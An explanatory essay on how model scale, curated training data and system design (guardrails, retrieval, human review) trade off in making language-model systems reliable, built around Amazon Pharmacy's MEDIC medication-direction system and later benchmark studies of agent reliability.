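# Whether scale, data curation and application design substitute for one another in building reliable language-model systems

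## What are scale, data curation and application design, and when does one replace another?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Companies usually build it into a larger system, with software that prepares the model's input, checks its output and decides what happens next. Such a system can be right nearly all the time and still be too unreliable for work in which one mistake can injure someone. A builder who wants fewer mistakes can use a larger model, better training examples, or more steps and checks around the model. All three cost money, so it matters how far one can replace another.

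Suppose a doctor prescribes methotrexate, a drug for arthritis, psoriasis and other diseases, with the direction "take 20 mg by mouth once weekly". The pharmacy enters the direction into its computer in a standard form, but mistakenly writes "once daily". *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study at Amazon Pharmacy, reports that this mistake can lead to a severe shortage of blood cells and even death. If a pharmacist corrects it before the drug reaches the patient, the pharmacy records a near-miss. The mistake is easy to make because weekly schedules are uncommon. The survey paper *Implementation status of safety measures to prevent errors with non-oncologic methotrexate* cites an American error rate of 0.4% of dispensed methotrexate packages.

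A language model could make the same mistake. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, a long first stage of training to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Patients take most medicines daily, so the text probably contains "once daily" far more often than "once weekly", and a model may produce "once daily" where it is wrong.

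Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task or domain, here doctors' directions paired with the versions that pharmacists approved. Retrieval requires no training. Software looks up reference text, such as the pharmacy's catalogue entry for methotrexate, and adds it to the model's prompt, which is its input text. A guardrail is a fixed rule that stops or alters the output when some condition holds, so its value depends on the condition. A rule that stops any direction without a frequency would let "once daily" through, while a rule that compares the frequency with the catalogue would stop it if the catalogue lists the weekly schedule.

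### Three factors with blurred borders

Scale means a model's parameter count and the computation used to train it. Developers often do not disclose these figures, and successive models differ in more than size, so "capability" is a safer term for comparing commercial models. Data curation means choosing, cleaning, labelling or synthesising the examples a model learns from, in pretraining or fine-tuning. Training on more text of the same kind counts as scale rather than curation, because it increases training computation. Application design covers everything a developer builds around a fixed model, including splitting the task into steps, retrieval, repeated calls, checks, rules and human review.

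Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, make a similar distinction to help regulators decide which company is responsible for what. They define a model as trained parameters and the architecture that applies them, and a system as a model plus an interface and any other components. Training data are grouped with the model because they shape its parameters, while a retrieval database is one of the system's other components. Scale and data curation therefore change the model, and application design changes the components around it.

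In real systems, these categories sometimes overlap. A filter on a model's output may be a handwritten rule or a second model with its own parameters and training data. Amazon's pharmacy system used a small fine-tuned model only to extract the parts of a medication direction, such as dose and frequency, and used rules to assemble them. The result depends on both labelling that model's training examples, which is data curation, and limiting the model to extraction, which is application design.

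Synthetic training data also blur the line between data curation and scale. Builders often obtain them from a stronger model, as in distillation, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". When a small model trained this way performs well, its data still depend on the teacher's scale, so data curation has not replaced scale altogether. Not all synthetic data require a stronger model. Pais and colleagues made theirs by recombining pieces of directions that experts had labelled.

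Application design can lean on a strong model too. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write the harness for a weaker one, meaning the software that calls a model, gives it tools and keeps track of its work. The strong models could look at 5% of the questions from four tests about what people believe and want. The best harness raised the weaker model's average score from 0.49 to 0.91 without any training, largely by moving unstable reasoning into ordinary code and by enforcing the answer format. A pharmacy could copy the arrangement and run a small model every day behind a harness that a large model wrote once. It would save on running costs, though it would still owe part of its reliability to scale. (A score of 0.91 also leaves nine wrong answers in a hundred, which no pharmacy would accept.)

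### Curves of equal failure

Suppose that a system's failure rate F depends on the amount of scale s, data curation d and application design a. Fix a target, say 100 errors in 10,000 prescriptions, and hold d constant. The combinations of s and a that hit the target form a curve, which economists, who draw the same picture for labour and machinery, call an isoquant. A factor is a substitute for another if more of it holds the failure rate steady when there is less of the other. The slope of the curve gives the rate of exchange:

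da/ds = −(∂F/∂s) / (∂F/∂a)

The numerator is how much a little more scale changes failures, and the denominator is how much a little more application design changes them. If further checks stop preventing errors, the denominator approaches zero and the curve becomes vertical, which means that more checking can't make up for a smaller model.

Two factors are full substitutes when enough of either can always make up for a lack of the other. The table below, like the others in this section, uses invented numbers and shows errors per 10,000 prescriptions.

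| | No checks | Basic checks | Extensive checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Medium model | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Large model | 100 | 50 | 25 |

The 100s on the diagonal form a curve of equal failure. A builder can reach that target with a large model alone, a small model with extensive checks, or something in between. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) adopts a similar hypothesis, in which performance depends only on the product of the computation spent on training and the computation spent on answering, so doubling the first while halving the second leaves performance unchanged.

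More often one would expect a limit. In this table each model size contributes errors of its own, which better data cannot remove.

| | Raw data | Cleaned data | Expert-labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 400 | 250 | 160 |
| Medium model | 310 | 160 | 70 |
| Large model | 270 | 120 | 30 |

At a target of 160 errors, expert labels let the small model match the medium one. At a target of 100, the small model cannot meet the target because 150 of its errors come from its size. Models trained on raw or merely cleaned data cannot meet it either, whatever their size. These numbers follow a pattern that *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) fits to pretraining, where a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is a sum of separate terms. One term, A/N^α, depends only on the number of parameters N, so better data does not reduce it. At a given model size, cleaner data can replace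 more data, but the loss stays above A/N^α plus a constant. The formula explains how a limit can arise, but it cannot be used to calculate the limit for a pharmacy because loss is not a count of harmful errors.

Two factors are complements if improving one increases the benefit of improving the other. Retrieval and scale may be complements when only the larger model can make proper use of a long retrieved catalogue entry.

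| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 400 | 380 |
| Large model | 350 | 60 |

Retrieval prevents 20 errors with the small model and 290 with the large one. Switching to the large model prevents 50 errors without retrieval and 320 with it. A builder who tested either improvement alone would have seen little benefit. Full substitutes show the opposite pattern. In the table of models and checks, basic checks halve the errors with either model, but that prevents 200 errors with the small model and only 50 with the large one.

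Two factors can be both substitutes and complements. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models on game records but withheld the training signal for one skill, replying to check. One such model still learned a good deal of the skill from the rest of the game. Among the legal replies, it ranked the move played highest in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. But it also placed about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for the fully trained model. This gap in skill widened as the models improved in other respects. When the researchers restored the missing signal, the most advanced chess models needed less than 1% of the data that a new model would have needed, excluding a short warm-up on other data. General progress had therefore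 replaced much of the specific data and made each remaining example more useful.

How far application design can replace scale can also depend on how reliable the system must be. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model, used as agent, summariser and corrector, completed 8.9% of tasks on a test of software agents, against 7.1% for a 33-billion-parameter model. Application design made up for a fourfold difference in size there, although the models come from different developers and differ in other ways. Because both failed more than 90% of the tasks, the result is weak evidence about a system that must fail in no more than one case in a thousand.

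### Two systems with 98% accuracy

The single number used so far to describe failure is not enough for high-reliability work. Suppose two systems each process 10,000 prescriptions, 1,000 of which are hard because the doctor's wording is ambiguous or incomplete. Both systems are right on 98% of the prescriptions they answer.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions answered | 10,000 | 8,000 |
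| Prescriptions passed to a technician | 0 | 2,000 |
| Wrong answers | 200 | 160 |
| Hard prescriptions answered | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong answers on hard prescriptions | 120 | 10 |
| Errors that could cause serious harm | 40 | 4 |

The systems differ first in coverage, the share of cases in which a system gives an answer instead of declining or passing the case to a person. System A has a coverage of 100% and system B of 80%. Technicians must handle the 2,000 prescriptions that B leaves unanswered. If they make mistakes on 2% of them, that adds 40 errors and brings B's total to 200, the same as A's, and B has the added cost of the technicians' wages.

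They differ more in severity, the amount of harm that an error can do. Leaving out "for pain" at the end of a direction is an error, and so is turning a weekly dose of methotrexate into a daily one. Even errors with the same drug vary: the case report *Acute methotrexate toxicity in a patient with psoriasis* cites a study of Danish registers in which nearly two-thirds of 173 errors led to harm, 15% to serious harm and nine to death. How much the difference between A and B matters depends on the weights. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, weight the most severe violations of an agent's constraints four times as heavily as the mildest. On that scale A's errors come out less than twice as bad as B's. If one serious error counts as much as a hundred trivial ones, they come out more than seven times as bad. Rabanser and colleagues themselves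 keep harm out of their overall reliability score, on the ground that averaging would hide rare catastrophes. (That score also includes consistency, whether a system behaves the same way when one runs it again.)

System B declines most of the hard cases, which hides its higher error rate on ordinary prescriptions. B makes 150 errors on 7,900 ordinary prescriptions (1.9%), while A makes 80 on 9,000 (0.9%). A has the better model, but B has the better rule for deciding which cases to decline. If A's model used B's rule, the same 2,000 prescriptions would go to a technician, and about 82 errors would remain among the 8,000 answers, assuming errors are spread evenly within the hard and the ordinary group. If A instead declined 2,000 prescriptions at random, 160 errors would remain, the same number as B makes.

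For this reason, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares systems at matched coverage, meaning that they answer the same share of questions. It records coverage separately from the error rate among the answers. In one of its examples, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second model gives far more right answers and far more wrong ones, but these figures don't show which model is better at declining, because the second might also reach 99% on the 5% of questions where it is most confident.

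The same problem occurs in real models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a test of factual questions. Their accuracy over all questions was nearly equal, at 22% and 24%, but the first answered 26% of the questions wrongly and the second 75%, because the first declined 52% and the second only 1%. Among the questions each model answered, the error rates work out to 54% and 76%, which is still a large gap but much smaller than the one between 26% and 75%. OpenAI adds that a model need not be large to decline when it should. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

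### What builders expect

Some builders expect better general models to replace most of the other work. If they are right, the next model will make a pharmacy's year of work on labels and rules redundant. The chess result gives this view some support, since general training taught much of a skill that nobody had trained directly. The main difficulty is that the chess model failed to follow a binding rule, and a pharmacy direction that is fluent and plausible but has the wrong frequency is much the same kind of failure.

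Others expect good data to substitute for scale. A pharmacy handles a narrow range of language, so a small model trained on the right examples may need little of what a large general model has learned. This argument is strongest when the task is stable and experts agree on the right answer. It is weaker when the pharmacy receives unusual prescriptions that no one thought to label, or when a larger model produced the curated data.

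A third expectation is that builders have to engineer reliability around the model, whatever its size and training. It draws on fields such as aviation, where, as Rabanser and colleagues note, the American regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Pais and colleagues follow this approach by confining their model to a narrow task and adding deterministic guardrails. Such guardrails reduce coverage, because a strict rule also blocks correct directions, and they need upkeep, because a rule that relies on a catalogue is only as reliable as the catalogue.

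People who hold these views could agree that almost any improvement helps a system that fails on 5% of its cases, but they disagree about how to remove the last few errors in 10,000. If a better model removes those errors at the same rate as the rest, rules and labels lose value over time. If the remaining errors come from facts the model never receives, such as a catalogue entry or a doctor's unstated intention, a larger model will keep making them until someone supplies the fact or blocks the answer.

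## What did Amazon Pharmacy's comparison of three systems find?

At Amazon Pharmacy, a prescription goes through two main stages before anyone packs the drug. In data entry, a technician types what the prescriber wrote into the pharmacy's computer, using standard wording that a patient can follow. Prescribers use abbreviations and jargon, and they sometimes leave things out. Pais and colleagues give the example of "500 mg before procedure", which doesn't tell the patient how many tablets to take. A technician might type "take one tablet by mouth before procedure" instead. In pharmacist verification, a pharmacist checks the typed direction, the drug, the patient's details and possible interactions with other medicines. A pharmacist who finds a mistake sends the prescription back, and the pharmacy records a near-miss.

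Amazon built MEDIC, short for "medication direction copilot", to help with data entry. When a technician opens a prescription, MEDIC suggests a direction, which the technician can accept, edit or ignore. A pharmacist still checks the result. The study therefore tests one part of a process that also includes the technician and the pharmacist. It leaves out multi-line directions, such as "one tablet in the morning and two before bedtime", which carry a higher risk of error but make up less than 2% of the pharmacy's directions.

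### How MEDIC writes a direction

Suppose a prescription reads "1 tab po qd for pain", where "po" and "qd" are Latin abbreviations for "by mouth" and "daily". MEDIC's first stage, normalisation, applies hundreds of rules based on pharmacists' knowledge to expand abbreviations and correct typing errors. The text becomes "one tablet by mouth once daily for pain".

The second stage uses DistilBERT, a small, fast language model distilled from the older BERT. Amazon fine-tuned it to mark the parts of a direction: the verb, dose, route, frequency and five kinds of additional information, such as the reason for taking the drug. The model should copy what the prescriber wrote, including any mistakes. If the prescriber wrote "apply" for a tablet, the model should return "apply", and the next stage is meant to handle the error.

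In the third stage, ordinary software looks up the drug in a catalogue, which Amazon compiled from two American government databases and its own records. The catalogue covers about 99% of the pharmacy's medicines. Each entry lists the parts that a direction for that drug needs and, for some parts, a preferred value. The example has no verb, so the software adds "take" (for a chewable tablet it could add "chew"). It then puts the parts in a fixed order to produce "take one tablet by mouth once daily for pain".

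MEDIC applies five guardrails before the technician sees a suggestion. If any is triggered, MEDIC makes no suggestion and the technician types the direction unaided.

| MEDIC stops if | Example |
|---|---|
| An extracted part conflicts with the catalogue | "Apply" for a tablet |
| A part has more than one value | One tablet in the morning and two at bedtime |
| There is a dose but no verb, for a drug that needs one | "One tablet by mouth daily", with no verb in the catalogue |
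| There is no frequency | "Take one tablet by mouth" |
| There is no dose, and the drug is a tablet or capsule | "Take by mouth once daily" |

Most of the protection against the methotrexate error comes from copying, because only the first guardrail could help, and only if the catalogue lists the weekly schedule. A model that writes a whole direction can replace the correct phrase with the more common one, whereas DistilBERT can only mark words that are already there. In Stanford University's *AI 'copilot' reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* (2025), study co-author Mohsen Bayati says that standard models "aren't penalized much during their training for small errors" of this kind.

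MEDIC also checks the technician's typing by comparing the parts of the typed directions with those of the original. It raises an alert if they differ, so typing "once daily" for "once weekly" should trigger one. Pais and colleagues tested this check on 795 past near-misses, and it flagged 95.1% of them. It did less well on wrong verbs and dose forms, mainly because the catalogue had gaps. All 795 cases contained an error, so the test could not measure the rate of false alarms. The check performed differently in daily use, which Pais and colleagues attribute to unpredictable human behaviour, system limitations and poor data.

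### A thousand labels and 1.5 million pairs

To train the extractor, pharmacy specialists labelled the parts of 1,000 past directions. Software then broke the labelled directions into patterns, such as verb–dose–route–frequency, and lists of values for each part. It produced 10,000 synthetic directions by picking patterns and filling their slots at random. Some of these make no clinical sense, but that matters little when the model only has to find the frequency, not judge it.

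Training on synthetic directions greatly improved extraction. Pais and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of marked parts that are correct with the share of real parts that the model finds, and has a maximum of 1. The score was about 0.70 with the 1,000 labelled directions alone, 0.90 with 5,000 synthetic directions and more than 0.99 with 10,000. Increasing the number to 100,000 brought no further gain. The final model got six of the 160,484 parts in the test wrong. This result almost certainly overstates its accuracy on real prescriptions, because the test directions came from the same generator as the training directions, and real prescriptions contain patterns and phrases that did not occur in the original thousand.

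The first system compared with MEDIC was T5, a model that turns one text into another. Amazon fine-tuned it on up to 1.5 million pairs, each consisting of a prescriber's wording and the final version that a pharmacist had approved. T5 wrote the whole direction, with no catalogue or guardrails. It had 1,500 times as many real examples as MEDIC, but this ratio understates what MEDIC needed. T5's pairs were a by-product of the pharmacy's ordinary work, while experts had to label MEDIC's examples by hand. Pharmacists also supplied the knowledge behind hundreds of rules and helped to curate the catalogue, work that the count of training examples doesn't include.

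The second system compared with MEDIC was Claude 2.1, a general model that Anthropic released in 2023. Pais and colleagues prompted it to act as a pharmacist and gave it between zero and ten example pairs. They describe T5 and BERT, the parent of DistilBERT, as having hundreds of millions of parameters, and newer general models as having tens to hundreds of billions. Very roughly, MEDIC represents application design with a little well-curated data, T5 represents a large amount of data, and Claude represents scale. But any two of the systems differ in more than one factor, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of any single factor.

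T5's learning curve is closer to a clean test because only the number of training pairs changes. Pais and colleagues scored T5 on 20,000 prescriptions with BLEU and METEOR, two standard measures of how closely a text matches a reference. After training on 100 pairs, T5 did worse than MEDIC's normalisation rules alone. It improved with 1,000 pairs, overtook Claude with 10,000, and with 1.5 million scored 0.74 on BLEU and 0.87 on METEOR, slightly ahead of MEDIC. On these measures, thousands of examples from the pharmacy made up for T5 being far smaller than Claude.

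The measure has a serious flaw, though, because a direction with the wrong number can still score well. "Every 4 hours" and "every 12 hours" differ by only that number. Matching the reference also rewards the pharmacy's house style, which T5 could learn from its training pairs and Claude had to pick up from ten pairs. Bayati told Stanford University that text matching was the wrong metric and that the right one was which outputs are safer for patients. Pharmacists reviewed only the version of T5 trained on 1.5 million pairs, so the study doesn't show how T5's near-misses fell as the training data grew.

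Pais and colleagues also tested a single change, passing the prescriptions through MEDIC's normalisation rules before giving them to T5. This made no significant difference at any of the five training sizes, even when T5 had only 100 training pairs, where one would expect the rules to help most if rules and data were substitutes.

### Near-misses on 1,200 prescriptions

For the main comparison, the reviewers read each system's suggestions for the same 1,200 prescriptions and marked the errors that would cause a near-miss if a technician accepted them. Pharmacists then judged how much harm each error could do. Amazon kept the absolute numbers confidential, so each result is given as a multiple of MEDIC's, with the 95% interval in brackets.

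| | MEDIC | T5, 1.5 million pairs | Claude 2.1, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-misses | 1 | 1.51 (1.03–2.31) | 4.38 (3.13–6.64) |
| Severe near-misses | 1 | No significant difference | 5.87 (2.1–19.0) |
| Average running time | 0.2 seconds | 1 second | About 8 seconds |

MEDIC's lead over Claude is large, but its lead over T5 is much less certain. The confidence interval nearly reaches 1, and the two did not differ significantly on errors in dose or frequency alone. Both T5 and MEDIC run on cheap processors without usage fees. Claude's errors included an extra insulin injection at bedtime, which could kill a patient who is also taking long-acting insulin. Adding examples to the prompt helped Claude, but by less each time.

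Amazon withheld the near-miss counts, but the widths of the intervals allow a rough estimate. For two independent counts a and b, the logarithm of their ratio has a variance of about 1/a + 1/b. By that formula, the interval for T5 corresponds to about 39 near-misses for MEDIC and 59 for T5, and the interval for Claude implies about 33 for MEDIC. The true counts are probably somewhat lower, because the systems processed the same prescriptions and will tend to fail on the same ones. MEDIC's suggestions would then contain a potential near-miss in perhaps 2% or 3% of all prescriptions. The same calculation gives about four severe near-misses for MEDIC and about twenty for Claude, and these small counts explain why the interval for severe near-misses is so wide. If these estimates are roughly right, MEDIC was far from reliable enough to work without the technician and the pharmacist.

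The comparison with Claude was also uneven. Claude's prompt included the prescriber's direction but no information about the drug, so Claude could not determine whether the medicine was a tablet, a cream or an injection, while MEDIC could look this up. The prompt also required Claude to output only a suggested direction, so it had no way to decline. Both are application design choices that a builder could revise without changing the model.

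Pais and colleagues did explore the first of these. They gave ten made-up but realistic prescriptions to Claude and two other general models of late 2023, ChatGPT4 and Gemini Pro. Without drug information, all the models wrongly assumed a tablet or capsule in two cases and made up "intramuscular" as the route in another. All of them improved when the prompt included the catalogue entry, though they still failed on at least one difficult case. Ten examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that missing facts caused some of the gap between Claude and MEDIC, and that retrieval would have narrowed it.

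### What happens when MEDIC declines

MEDIC's guardrails stopped it from making a suggestion in about 20% of the 1,200 cases. Pais and colleagues also compared the systems on the other 80%, and the order reversed. T5 made 0.58 times as many near-misses as MEDIC (interval 0.33 to 0.92), even though the guardrails had already removed the cases where MEDIC's extraction looked suspicious, which should have favoured MEDIC.

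A little arithmetic shows where T5's errors were. Call MEDIC's near-misses one unit, and count a stopped case as no near-miss. T5 made 1.51 units in total and 0.58 units on the cases that MEDIC answered, so the remaining 0.93 units fell on the cases that MEDIC declined. Dividing by the share of cases gives T5's relative error rate in each group:

0.58 / 0.8 ≈ 0.73 where MEDIC answered

0.93 / 0.2 ≈ 4.65 where MEDIC declined

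T5's error rate was therefore about six times higher on the cases that MEDIC declined. Pais and colleagues do not report this factor, which is calculated from rounded figures. They rounded the 80% to the nearest multiple of 20%, so the true share could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, and the factor anywhere from about 4 to 14. The intervals around 1.51 and 0.58 add further uncertainty.

The direction of the effect makes sense because many of the stopped cases lack a frequency or a dose, or conflict with the catalogue. T5 was trained on the directions that pharmacists finally approved, which for an incomplete prescription may include facts that a technician got elsewhere, perhaps by calling the prescriber. A model trained this way can learn to fill in missing details with whatever usually goes there. Pais and colleagues found that T5 did produce directions for these cases, with misleadingly high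 confidence scores, so discarding its least confident answers could not have replaced the guardrails.

The obvious next step is to combine the two systems, using MEDIC to determine whether a case is safe to answer and T5 to write the direction. The table shows near-misses as multiples of MEDIC's total.

| | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| MEDIC's extraction and assembly | Not reported | 1.00 |
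| T5, 1.5 million pairs | 1.51 | 0.58 |

The guardrails would remove about 60% of T5's near-misses, and T5 with the guardrails would make about 40% fewer near-misses than MEDIC. Pais and colleagues don't report testing this combination, although it would take only slightly more than a second per prescription.

This suggests that large data and guardrails are complements, since the best result in the table needs both. But the table has no result for MEDIC's extraction without guardrails. The guardrails reduced T5's total by 0.93 units. If MEDIC's extraction would have made more than 1.93 units without them, they helped the system with less data even more, and in that respect the two factors are substitutes. It is more certain that 1.5 million training pairs did not make the guardrails unnecessary.

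Counting a stopped case as no near-miss also favors MEDIC, because a technician still has to type those directions and could make mistakes. MEDIC's 0.51-unit lead over T5 would disappear if technicians working unaided made 0.51 units of near-misses on the stopped cases, a little over half of what T5 made on them. The study doesn't report an error rate for technicians on these cases. The comparison also leaves out that a technician would catch some of T5's errors.

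### The trial in the working pharmacy

After the comparison, Amazon put MEDIC into daily use in place of its existing system, which combined rules with machine learning. Near-misses involving directions fell by 33%, with an interval of 26% to 40%. PSNet, the American government's patient-safety site, misprints this figure as 3% in its summary of the paper by Pais and colleagues. Even with MEDIC's guardrails, the share of prescriptions with a suggestion rose by 18.3%. Technicians adopted suggestions 28.5% more often and edited the adopted ones 44.3% less.

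The trial compared the pharmacy before and after the change, with no group of technicians who kept using the old system over the same period. Changes in staff, workload or the mix of prescriptions could account for part of the fall. MEDIC also kept changing during the trial, because specialists updated the catalogue and the training data using cases where technicians had rejected a suggestion or rewritten much of it.

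The trial also cannot show which part of MEDIC reduced near-misses, because technicians got the new suggestions and the new typing alerts together, and both depend on the rules, the labelled data and the catalogue. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, nevertheless writes on its blog that fine-tuning "enabled a 33% reduction in dangerous medication errors" at Amazon Pharmacy. The trial did not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, and it counted all near-misses in directions, whether or not they were dangerous.

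Near-misses fall if technicians make fewer mistakes, but they also fall if pharmacists overlook more of them, for instance because the suggestions look tidy. Bayati calls near-misses a proxy for errors, and the study includes no count of errors that reached patients and no patient feedback on the directions. Commenting on the study in *Using AI to improve medication safety*, Westbrook, Wabe and Raban (2024) accept that language models can translate prescriptions into plain English, but argue that reducing medication errors for patients will require interventions that go further.

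Amazon has since reported a larger reduction in near-misses. Amazon Science's *The life of a prescription at Amazon Pharmacy* puts it at 50% and attributes it to a wider automated process that also checks the drug's name, form and strength. The article does not explain how the reduction was measured.

### Later comparisons on similar tasks

Amazon does not appear to have repeated the comparison with newer models. Chen and Pais still gave the original figures of 1.51, 4.38 and 33% in *Gen AI Applications in Amazon Pharmacy*, presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2025. Other researchers have compared general models with smaller or older systems on related tasks, with mixed results.

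*Structuring medication signeturs as a language regression task* (Garcia-Agundez, Kay and colleagues, 2024) found a clear advantage for scale. Models had to work out the average daily dose from a prescriber's direction, for two drugs with complicated schedules. With 100 examples in its prompt, GPT-4 came within 1% of the average dose for 94% of directions for each drug. The better of two small fine-tuned BERT variants did so for 28% of directions for one drug and 16% for the other, although it had trained on thousands of directions for the second drug. The small models had to produce the dose as a single number, which required arithmetic on phrases like "two tablets on Monday and Friday only". DistilBERT did not have to calculate anything in MEDIC, because Amazon had reduced its task to marking words. Application design therefore explains part of the small model's apparent success at Amazon.

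*Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure* (Haaker, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with RxSig, a set of handwritten patterns that one of the researchers had developed earlier for opioid prescriptions. The results differed because RxSig declines to give a dose if any number in the direction is left over once it has extracted the parts it recognises. GPT-4o extracted 7,051 doses correctly and 179 wrongly, while RxSig extracted 6,845 correctly and 71 wrongly. GPT-4o therefore gave 314 more answers, with 206 more correct and 108 more wrong. In one error, GPT-4o read "take 1/2 tablet (50 mg) by mouth every day" as 25 mg a day. Haaker and colleagues prefer the system with fewer wrong answers because a clinician is likely to review a direction marked as uncertain but may act on a wrong dose.

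The work most similar to MEDIC comes from France. In *Structuration Automatique de la Posologie en Français*, Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada and colleagues (2025) compared language models with their company's older pipeline, which, like MEDIC, combines a small fine-tuned extractor with handwritten rules. With simple prompts, seven general models got between 6% and 51% of directions completely right. Only fine-tuned models matched the pipeline, and they were trained on directions that the pipeline had structured. In the best arrangement, which reached 91% accuracy, the pipeline handled the cases where its confidence was high and passed the rest to a language model. To decide which cases to pass on, Bobkova and colleagues trained a separate set of small models on 600 sentences that people had labeled according to whether the pipeline got them right.

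## Does a more capable model become more reliable by itself?

Claude 2.1, which made the most near-misses in Amazon's comparison, dates from 2023. Later general models are much more capable, so a pharmacy might hope to wait for one that seldom fails instead of using labels and guardrails. The best evidence on this comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

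Each model worked as an agent, able to use tools and take several steps to finish a task. On the first benchmark, GAIA, agents searched the web, read files and ran code to answer 165 questions. On the second, τ-bench, they dealt with a simulated airline customer and changed bookings in a database under the airline's rules on refunds and changes. These tasks differ greatly from typing prescriptions, although the airline tasks also involve binding rules and exact amounts.

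Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded each task in five ways, made some tool calls fail, and changed the format of the data, for instance from "14:00" to "2:00 PM". Agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, checked the records of their work for broken rules.

### Four measures of reliability

Consistency is the degree to which an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task. Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when the wording, the tools or the data format change. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Bounded severity, which Rabanser and colleagues call safety, combines how often an agent breaks rules with how much harm the violations could do.

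For the results of repeated runs they use the following formula, where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has a p of 0.8 and scores 0.6², or 0.36. An agent that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or in none, because always failing is also consistent. The final score is the average over all tasks. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the researchers publish their results, the preprint used a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Figures quoted from the preprint therefore make agents look less consistent than they were.

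Succeeding at least once is much easier than succeeding every time. If an agent has a chance p of completing a task and its runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. With a p of 0.9 and five runs, these are 0.99999 and 0.59. The chance of at least one success is useful when someone can pick out the best attempt, as a programmer can by running tests, but the chance of succeeding every time is the relevant measure for a system that acts on whatever it produces.

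Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose one agent always completes the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, while another has a 90% chance of completing each task. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 90% of the tasks and the second on 59%. Their outcome consistency scores are 1 and 0.64, respectively.

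On 10,000 different prescriptions, each processed once, both agents would still make about 1,000 errors. The first agent's errors are easier to deal with because a tester can find the kind of prescription it gets wrong and write a guardrail for it, whereas the second agent's errors could turn up anywhere. Consistency thus complements this kind of application design by making each guardrail more useful, even though it doesn't lower the failure rate itself.

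### Accuracy rose more than reliability

The table below sorts the 15 agents in the tracker by accuracy into three groups of five and gives each group's average scores. Calibration measures whether an agent is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed, so assigning confidence at random would score 0.5. "Mildness" would be 1 if violations did no harm. Overall reliability is the researchers' average of consistency, predictability and robustness.

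| | Five least accurate | Middle five | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Tasks without a violation | 85% | 93% | 97% |
| Mildness of violations | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

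Accuracy more than doubles from the first group to the last, while overall reliability rises by 0.12. The pattern over time is similar. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

Calibration improved much more than discrimination. The better agents' confidence matches their overall accuracy fairly well, but it is not much better than weaker agents' confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. A pharmacy needs discrimination if the model is to decide which prescriptions to pass to a technician. On the airline tasks, declining the lowest-confidence cases worked no better than declining at random for most agents, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. T5 had the same weakness at Amazon, where it gave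 high confidence scores to directions that MEDIC's guardrails had stopped.

More capable agents also broke rules much less often, in about 3% of tasks compared with 15% for less capable agents. Their violations were nearly as serious on average, though the average for the best agents rests on few cases. The most common violation on the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund. This is a concern for a pharmacy, since a wrong dose is also a wrong number in an otherwise sensible answer.

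The models handled broken tools very well, but this part of the test was mild. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault. According to the pseudocode in the appendix, the software around the model then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The share of calls that ended in a failure the model had to deal with was therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. Rewording was a harder test, and it separated the models more clearly. It is also closer to pharmacy work, because prescribers write the same direction in many ways.

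### Why smaller models can be more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues also found that larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and better at following rules, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. The companies don't publish the sizes of these models, so "smaller" means the versions designed to be fast and cheap, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

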